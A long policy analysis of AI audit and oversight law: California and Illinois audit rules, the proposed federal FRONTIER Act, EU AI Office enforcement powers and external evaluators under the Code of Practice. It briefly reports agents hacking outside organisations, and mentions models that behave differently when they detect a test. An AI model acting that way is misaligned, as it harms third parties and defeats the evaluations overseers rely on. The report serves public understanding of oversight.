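At a hearing on 1 July, the Assembly committee gave two of the appointments to legislative leaders, because the advocacy group Encode feared that the governor would have too much influence. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the commission's seven members could not know enough to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also said the bill left unclear whether the commission had to follow the state's usual rulemaking procedures, which allow for public comment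 and court review.

The final law has no commission and no state-written safety standards. The Government Operations Agency will consult working groups and identify standards that others have written. These groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The change met the Chamber's main objection, which may or may not have been the reason for it. It also left California able to decide who is qualified to assess a model, but without a common standard for what the model must achieve, so two IVOs could use different methods and reach different conclusions about the same model.

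In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney presented SB 813 as carrying out a main recommendation of Newsom's expert panel. It does so only in part, because Bommasani and colleagues had called third-party risk assessment essential and the bill makes it optional. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and that the two laws were a first step towards further auditing requirements.

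### Can the law create a profession?

Opponents of compulsory audits often argue that hardly anyone is competent to do them. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations made this case in a letter against AB 1405, which the Assembly committee quotes. They called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive auditing standards, rules for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources for such complex work. They argued that it mattered more for auditors to be certified professionals, bound by clear standards and answerable for misconduct, than to be outsiders.

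The Illinois law supports this objection. Its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, where professional bodies spent decades writing such standards. An accountant can use some methods from those standards to check whether a company follows its internal procedures, but they help much less in deciding whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was thorough enough to count as the one the company had promised.

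The committee drew the opposite conclusion from the same letter. If the obstacle was that nobody had settled who could audit, by what standards and with what safeguards, the legislature could start to do so. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also argued that California needed a baseline for who could credibly evaluate AI, and that SB 813 and AB 1405 would create one. On this view, the shortage is a reason to legislate, because firms will not invest in a profession that has no recognised qualifications and few customers.

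A registry deals with only part of that problem. It can exclude dishonest auditors and help buyers compare the rest, but an audit firm also needs paying clients before it can hire and train specialists. California's laws don't guarantee it any. Illinois creates demand, but only from the few companies above its thresholds. An auditor with three or four possible clients depends heavily on each one, even if it owns no shares in any of them. Anthropic's framework suggests that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any single developer. Neither Illinois nor California adopted this.

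SB 813 tried to supply what the trade associations had said was missing, but TechNet opposed it outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless McNerney amended it. The Chamber preferred established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. These bodies might produce better standards, but frontier developers would probably release several generations of models in the meantime.

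TechNet mainly argued that a California definition of exceptional safety would add to a patchwork of state rules. Ohio was considering its own IVO scheme and Connecticut a pilot programme, so a company could face incompatible ideas of good practice. The final text of SB 813 removed much of the basis for this complaint. It dropped the definition TechNet had criticised, and it requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept equivalent audits where practicable. TechNet also warned that the bill would overlap with audit requirements for frontier models in SB 1119 and AB 2023. The committee describes both as bills on companion chatbots, so the overlap is smaller than TechNet suggested.

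### The June draft in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would license IVOs to audit developers with revenue above $500 million. Congress would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

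The California Assembly committee reports that developers would have had to hire an IVO twice a year. The IVO would have checked whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Illinois requires only the first check. The IVO would have reported to CAISI and could have referred violations to the attorney general. The draft would also have protected IVOs from claims for losses caused by models they had audited. This protection would have made auditing more attractive to new firms but removed one reason to do it carefully.

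In exchange, the draft would have suspended state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. The suspension would have ended three years after enactment and exempted general laws and rules on how people use AI. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law were all obvious candidates. If Congress had passed the draft in 2026, the suspension would have lasted until 2029, so Illinois might have lost its first round of audits.

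Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also criticized the draft, calling overriding state laws a "non-starter".

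### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, based on the draft's rules for frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates the two kinds of check that the draft combined and applies the more demanding one only to the biggest companies.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
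|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the previous three years | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Annual compliance audit | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |
| Main question | Does the company follow its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
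| Reports | Every year | On the audit every year, on the assessment at least every six months |

The compliance audit follows the Illinois clause almost word for word but adds access to staff and systems. The spending test also addresses a weakness in the state laws, which rely on revenue alone.

The assessment would be a new kind of oversight in the United States. An IVO would judge whether, with the company's safeguards in place, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each was. There is no agreed method for this calculation. An assessor might have to weigh faster medical research against a small and disputed chance of a mass-casualty attack.

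The bill tries to keep IVOs honest in two ways. IVOs would send each report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not press for changes before officials saw it. The department would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. The threat of losing a licence would counteract the temptation to please a paying client, but it might also lead IVOs to recommend every conceivable precaution to protect themselves.

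Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, praised the bill for licensing competing verifiers who can improve their methods, rather than fixing one method in law. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also preferred this approach over writing detailed technical standards into a statute. But the approach depends heavily on the department, because if it were slow to revoke licences, developers could hire the most lenient IVO.

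The bill allows for the shortage of auditors. Very large developers would not need an assessment until at least a year after the department had licensed an IVO with the capacity to do the work. If no suitable firm applied, the duty would never begin. The annual compliance audit has no such condition and would start a year after enactment.

The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act want one national standard for transparency, auditing and incident reports (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the bill would displace state rules on these subjects but leave states free to protect consumers and children. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and sue developers for breaking the federal transparency and audit rules. BillTrack50 says the bill would also let the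 Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law gives its officials this emergency power.

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of 9 September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, Illinois's audit requirement will begin a year later.

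## What can the EU AI Office do to a model provider directly?

The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's documents, test its models and require changes, and the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses. In California and New York, no official can test a frontier model or order its developer to change it. The conditions attached to each EU power affect how much it can achieve.

### What providers owe

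Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and provide it to the AI Office on request. They must give downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

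Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of a guide to the Act that this nonprofit maintains. They must:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
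- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The duty to mitigate goes further than anything in the American state laws. A company that fully followed a weak framework could still break Article 55 if it left a serious risk unmitigated. Most relevant providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will, the Future of Life Institute explains. The Office can therefore learn about a model while the company is still training it. Most providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

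### When enforcement began, and for which models

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office used that year to collect information from providers and discuss how they assess and reduce risks. It had to rely on their consent. For example, The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to give the EU access to its Mythos model after months of requests from officials.

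The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This exception matters less over time because frontier developers often replace their main models.

Two regulations from July 2026 affect how a case runs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for testing models and imposing fines. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, gave the Office stronger powers over some of the products that model providers build, but did not change its powers over the providers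 themselves.

The model duties apply only to a provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company can do this by selling access to the model or by building it into its own product. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as running it in a process that is essential to a service for customers.

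The AI Office would find it harder to act on a model that stays in the laboratory. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, which is in tension with that exclusion. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers two incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents hacked outside organisations. The American laws are clearer on this point, since California and New York expressly require large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use.

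### Who enforces the rules, and what can start a case

Article 88 of the Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the duties of model providers and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act sometimes names the Office and sometimes the Commission, but they are legally the same body.

Christoph contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, which is enforced by 27 national authorities, some of which have too few resources and produce inconsistent results. A single regulator avoids that problem, but nobody else can take over if the Commission decides not to act. National authorities that supervise AI products can ask the Commission to use its powers, but only when they need it to for their own work.

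The Office can monitor a company without suspecting a violation. *Article 89* of the Act, which Springlex reproduces online, allows it to take the actions necessary to check whether providers comply, including whether they follow an approved code of practice. The Act sets no separate fine for ignoring an informal question at this stage, but the Future of Life Institute argues that the Commission could probably still fine a company for breaching its general duty to cooperate.

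A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a problem, and downstream providers have a formal right to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and attach evidence where they can. The Commission promises confidentiality but does not accept anonymous complaints from them. This may deter a small company that depends on the provider it is accusing. People with a professional connection to a provider can use a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool.

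The Act gives members of the public no such right over models. They can complain to a national authority, which must consider the complaint in its own work. The Future of Life Institute suggests that the authority could then ask the Commission to act against the model's provider, but acknowledges that this reading is unconfirmed.

### Demanding documents

The power to request information has the lowest threshold, because the Commission does not have to show that a model is dangerous or that the company has done anything wrong. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can ask for the documentation that providers must keep, or for any other information it needs to assess whether they comply.

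The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. A company could object that some of the information is irrelevant to compliance. Under the article, the company remains fully responsible for what its lawyers submit, including any misleading answers.

The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request, without first proving that it broke one of its safety duties. This matters when the documents the company withholds are the evidence needed to prove a breach. New York's office has no comparable power.

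The Office calls informal technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers where these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

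Under Article 91, a model provider "shall supply the information requested", although the word "request" in the article's title could suggest that answering is optional. The article has no voluntary category like the "simple request" about an AI product in the AI Omnibus, which a company may decline, though any answer it gives must be accurate.

### Testing the model

The power to evaluate a model is harder to use. *Article 92* allows the Office to test any general-purpose model for compliance if the provider's documents and answers are insufficient, and to test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk across the EU. In both cases, the Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

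Christoph describes the Office's powers as a sequence from documents to testing, which is accurate for compliance checks. When the Office investigates a systemic risk, however, the article does not require it to ask for documents first. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards before it requests access, but this step is always optional. Evaluation is therefore legally a last resort for most general-purpose models, but not for the most capable ones. Because the Office prefers dialogue, evaluation will probably still come late in most cases.

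Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends requests to a model, and through other technical means, including source code. The procedural regulation goes much further. Access may also include:

- the model's weights;
- the computers that run it;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it works;
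- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

Deeper access could change a test's results. An outsider with only ordinary API access sees the model's answers after the provider has filtered them. With deeper access, an evaluator could switch off a safeguard to see what the model does without it, or look for signs that the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

The Commission can also require the provider to disable logs that would record the evaluators' work, because a company that could read the test questions might train the model to handle them without making it any safer. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds too, so that a provider cannot grant access but make it too slow for a large test.

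The access the Commission demands to a model must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and its decision must specify the tools, conditions and deadline. A narrow evaluation of the model's refusals, for example, would hardly justify a demand for its weights. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider can object to an expert who is not independent, but it cannot choose the expert itself. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to give access.

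### Requiring changes

Once the Office has found a problem, the Commission can request one of three kinds of measure under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. A provider that ignores a request can be fined, so in practice it works much like an order.

| Measure | Condition in the article |
|---|---|
| Comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54 | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Reduce a systemic risk | The same, and an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
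| Restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it | "Necessary and appropriate" |

The power in the first row covers Article 53, on documentation and copyright, and Article 54, on the representatives of foreign companies, but not Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Future of Life Institute summarises this power as covering providers' obligations in general, which is broader than the text. If a company's cybersecurity were poor, the Commission could fine it for breaking Article 55, but would seem to need an evaluation of the model before it could require better security.

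An evaluation takes time, and testing the model's answers would not reveal some failures, such as lax control over who can copy the weights. The regulation's broad definition of access helps because it includes the infrastructure that hosts the model.

The harshest measures, in the third row, do not expressly require an evaluation, so on paper the Commission could ask a company to withdraw a model more easily than to repair it. The words "necessary and appropriate" make this unlikely, since a company could argue in court that a lighter measure would have worked. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reserved restriction, withdrawal and recall for "extreme cases". A recall would also achieve little if the provider had published the weights, because nobody can retrieve copies that people have already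 downloaded.

Many cases may end in an agreement. During a structured dialogue, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to take certain steps, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules. The Commission gets a quicker, enforceable result, but other companies learn less about what the law requires.

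### The company's defence, the fine and the courts

Article 94 of the EU AI Act (Mishcon de Reya) gives model providers facing action by the Commission the same procedural rights as companies that sell ordinary products in the EU. In general, an authority must explain its reasons and let the company respond before acting against it, unless the matter is too urgent.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The company's own staff can then see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed, while named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file. This protects other companies' secrets, but it could weaken a defence that depends on engineering details, because the people who built the model may not see all the evidence.

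The European Commission's text of *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that has, intentionally or negligently:

- broken the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignored a request for information or given a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to carry out a measure under Article 93;
- failed to give access for an evaluation.

The maximum fine in each case is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1 percent or €7.5 million. A lower maximum would have given a company with something to hide a reason to refuse and pay the smaller fine.

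The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3 percent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. An EU fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and the Commission must also consider any commitments the company has made, including under a code of practice.

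Another weakness of Article 101 is that the sentence creating the Commission's power to penalize companies mentions only fines. The article does mention periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but it does so when explaining how to set the amount of a penalty. A company that withheld its model would therefore face one large fine, and perhaps another later, but not a penalty that grew daily.

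The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. Time spent in court does not count.

A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over it and can cancel, reduce or increase it. Article 101 gives the court this power only over fines. If another decision is unlawful, such as a demand for access or a request to withdraw a model, the EU treaties allow the court to annul it but not to rewrite it. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so a company that wanted to keep selling its model in the meantime would have to ask the court to suspend it.

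### Stronger powers over a company's own products

The AI Omnibus made the Office the only supervisor of most AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The exceptions include systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, and some systems for police, border authorities, banks and courts. For the products it supervises, the Office has several tools that the articles on models do not expressly provide.

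| Tool | Against a model provider | Against the maker of a product built on its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Enter business premises | Not provided | Yes, within the EU |
| Question staff during an inspection | Not provided | Yes |
| Order a company to preserve documents | Not provided | Yes |
| Impose daily penalties | No clear power | Up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover |
| Recover the cost of enforcement | Not provided | Yes, if the company broke the rules |

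A company can therefore face an inspection over its chatbot but not, it seems, over the model inside it. An investigation of the chatbot may still overlap with one of the model. The Omnibus lets the Office use information from an inspection only "for the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act, which also contains the duties of model providers. If inspectors examining a chatbot found evidence that the company had hidden a test result, the Office could argue that it could use that evidence in a case about the model. The company might reply that the Office had used a product inspection to get around the limits of Article 92.

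These inspections are also limited to premises in the EU, and the leading American developers do much of their research and training elsewhere. Under Article 92, however, the provider must give the Office access to the model wherever the model is kept.

### Does a model need approval before release?

A provider can release a general-purpose model without the Office's permission. It must notify the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, but it does not have to wait for an answer. A launch does not have to wait for an evaluation either. The Next Web reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before they become available in the region, but Article 92 does not mention release. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 was stricter on this point because it required an auditor's certificate before release.

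The procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act, and it can act before it opens formal proceedings. It could therefore try to stop a launch if a provider's own documents showed that the new model lacked basic safeguards.

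A company would have good grounds to challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures in court. The Act authorised the Commission to write rules on conducting evaluations and protecting companies in proceedings over fines, but none of its articles on model providers expressly mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability, and that the regulation only sets out a fast procedure for doing so. Until a court decides, a provider could dispute both the order and any fine for ignoring it. The order would also be difficult to justify for a model still in research, given how the Act defines a general-purpose AI model.

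A small group of AI products does need approval before release. The Omnibus makes the Office responsible for checking high-risk systems that fall under its supervision and need an outside assessment before sale. The Commission must delegate these checks to certified private bodies, which act on its behalf and charge the company. The main high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

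### Does the Office have the staff and the will?

The Office needs skilled staff to use these powers. Full access to a model's weights, for example, helps only if the Office has engineers who can design a test, run it and interpret the results. A Commission official said in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that wants active enforcement, said only about 35 people worked on enforcement and argued that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

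Christoph calls the Office significantly under-resourced and says qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus gave the Office more products to supervise. Its preamble says the Commission should provide enough permanent specialists, but it sets no number and leaves funding to the EU's normal budget process.

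The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that it can open cases quickly but take a long time to punish anyone. The main duties of the Digital Services Act began to apply to those platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months and later pursued TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the investigations still made platforms take the law more seriously. But the team behind them was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition law, which the AI Office lacks.

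Political pressure could also slow enforcement. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Most frontier developers are American, and the Commission would decide on any fine while also negotiating trade for the EU. SaferAI and other groups urged the Commission's leaders in a letter before August to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

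## Where do outside experts enter the European system?

The Commission can appoint outside experts to help the AI Office investigate a model, and a scientific panel can warn the Office about a dangerous one. Most large providers have also promised to let outsiders test their most capable models before release. These outsiders differ in who appoints them and who receives their findings.

| Outside expert | Who appoints them | Who receives their findings |
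|---|---|---|
| Expert evaluating a model for the Commission | The Commission | The Commission |
| Member of the scientific panel | The Commission | The AI Office |
| External evaluator under the Code of Practice | The provider | The provider, which passes any report on to the AI Office |
| Notified body, for some high-risk AI systems | The system's maker, from a list of approved bodies | The maker, which needs a certificate before it can sell the system |

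### Experts who work for the Commission

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can have independent experts evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission's July 2026 regulation on evaluations allows it to invite applications and keep a standing list of suitable experts, then choose from that list later without another competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use a procedure in the EU's general financial rules. The standing list would be most useful in an urgent case, when a new public call could take weeks.

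The Commission must judge whether an expert is independent of every AI provider, including providers not under investigation. It must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission, and contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. The regulation treats these as factors to weigh, so recent work for a developer does not automatically exclude an expert. A strict ban might leave the Commission with hardly anyone to appoint, because many of the few qualified evaluators probably learned their work by testing models for developers.

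The Commission may dismiss an expert if a provider objects and proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This high standard makes it hard for a company to stall an evaluation by objecting to the expert. The Commission may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information, or whose independence is in serious doubt because of a change in circumstances.

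### The scientific panel and its alerts

The European Commission filled all 60 places on the scientific panel in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. Members serve renewable two-year terms and publish their declarations of interest. They may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

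The panel's membership also depends on nationality. If suitable candidates apply, it must include between one and three people from each of the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries, which leaves no more than 12 places for everyone else. Many specialists in testing frontier models are American or British and have to compete for those 12 places.

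Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert needs a majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. If it asks the panel for more details, the two weeks start only when it receives them. If it decides to act, it must first inform the European AI Board, and three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

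The Office must make a decision on an alert, but it can close the alert without opening a case. The regulation doesn't expressly require it to explain why, although it must give reasons when it refuses to help the panel obtain information. The Office can also investigate a systemic risk without an alert.

The panel cannot itself demand documents from providers. A rapporteur, the member the Commission appoints to lead a task, can ask the AI Office to obtain them, but only with the support of a third of the panel. The Office refuses if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and up to two colleagues may see the documents, so the other members might have to vote on an alert without reading the main evidence.

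Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they would apparently do this work unpaid. The panel may therefore spend most of its time on risks the Office has already noticed.

### Evaluators whom the provider chooses

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security commitments, which apply only to models with systemic risk.

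Before placing such a model on the market, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test it, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

- **The model is "similarly safe or safer".** The provider must compare it with a reference model whose risks are acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm.
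- **The provider cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It can then go ahead, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify for the first exception, but a much more capable flagship could not. Outsiders need not have tested the reference model. It can be any model that was on the market before the chapter was published, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

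The second exception depends on how strictly the provider judges its applicants. Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to have expertise in the risk in question, experience in testing models and adequate information security. Evaluators must also be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider. This definition doesn't ban payment or specify how much of an evaluator's income can come from one company. In June 2026 the AI Office was still developing more detailed requirements and invited experts to discuss them at a workshop planned for 15 July, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

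Under the Code, evaluators should get adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes access to its internal activity and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and answers without their permission.

These evaluators examine the model and do not audit the company. The Code also requires signatories to check at least once a year whether they have followed their own safety framework and whether it is still adequate. They do this check themselves, and may bring in outside auditors if they think it appropriate. Illinois requires an outside auditor to check a developer's compliance with its own framework, but does not require outside testing of its models.

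### How the findings reach the AI Office

The external evaluators' findings reach the AI Office through the Model Report, which a signatory must send by the time it places the model on the market. Only national security laws can justify redactions in the Office's copy. Under the rules that Samwald and colleagues drafted, the provider must:

- include any available reports from the external evaluators;
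- explain why it chose those evaluators;
- describe the access and resources they received, or arrange for them to tell the Office directly;
- explain whether and how their input affected the decision to release the model;
- if no outsider tested the model, justify the exception it relied on.

The provider can send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. It must first send an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model, but this does not have to include the evaluators' reports. The Office might therefore read an evaluator's warning three weeks after the model's launch. Confidentiality agreements can also keep some findings out of the Model Report, although the Office can use its formal powers to demand them. Under the FRONTIER Act proposed in Congress, by contrast, assessors would send their reports to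 the government and the developer at the same time.

Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, unless those models qualify as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections resemble the safe harbour for researchers that Newsom's experts favoured and SB 53 left out, but they cover only evaluators the provider has accepted.

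### The dispute over outside testing

The Code's external testing requirement changed several times. The first draft required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model and listed the AI Office as one possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final text no longer mentions the Office as a tester.

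The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required companies to include external assessors' reports in the Model Report. But its schedule of tests mentioned external evaluators only "where appropriate", which left room for companies to avoid them. The third draft, published in March 2025, made them harder to avoid. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, welcomed the change but complained that the drafters had considerably weakened other safeguards since the first version.

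Technology industry bodies called the external assessments in the third draft "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued against them in more detail. The paper probably came from Microsoft. The Lobbyregister (2026) page listing it has the same time stamp, to the second, as the entry for Microsoft's German subsidiary in the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

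The paper argued that the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models but lets them choose between internal and external testing. It also argued that there were few qualified assessors and no established way to judge the quality of their work, so compulsory assessments would use up limited safety resources for little benefit. It recommended that the Code merely encourage external assessment before release, and only if the model posed more risk than existing ones, the provider lacked enough expertise of its own, and qualified assessors were available. The largest developers employ many of the world's leading AI researchers, so they could nearly always have argued that they had enough expertise.

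Soder and Oueslati (2025) took the other side in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement from the think tank Interface. They argued that a company has a financial interest in passing its own tests, and that testers of general-purpose models have so much freedom in choosing their methods that the results can easily be biased. They also argued that start-ups building products on a large provider's model lack the bargaining power to demand proof of its safety. They wanted external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. In a letter to the Commission's president on 25 June 2025, a group including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu also called for compulsory third-party testing (quoted in CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*).

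The final Code gave neither side everything it wanted. It makes external evaluation the default, and its example of an adequate search lasts 20 business days, the same as the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati proposed. It also exempts models that add no material risk, which is close to the first condition in the industry paper, but a provider cannot avoid outside evaluators just because its own staff are experts. These similarities do not show who persuaded the drafters, since the exceptions may have come from earlier drafts or other participants.

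The duty's scope also appears to have narrowed. Soder and Oueslati described the measure under debate in March as an independent review of the provider's risk management together with a series of tests. The final text requires only the tests and lacks the accreditation scheme for evaluators that they had recommended.

### What happens if a provider refuses to sign

Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. It has therefore accepted the external evaluation commitment, but must find another way to show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign the Code.

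Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, but it must still comply with the AI Act. Providers can show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission cannot fine Meta for declining to sign, but it can fine the company if its models pose systemic risks and it fails to assess or mitigate them.

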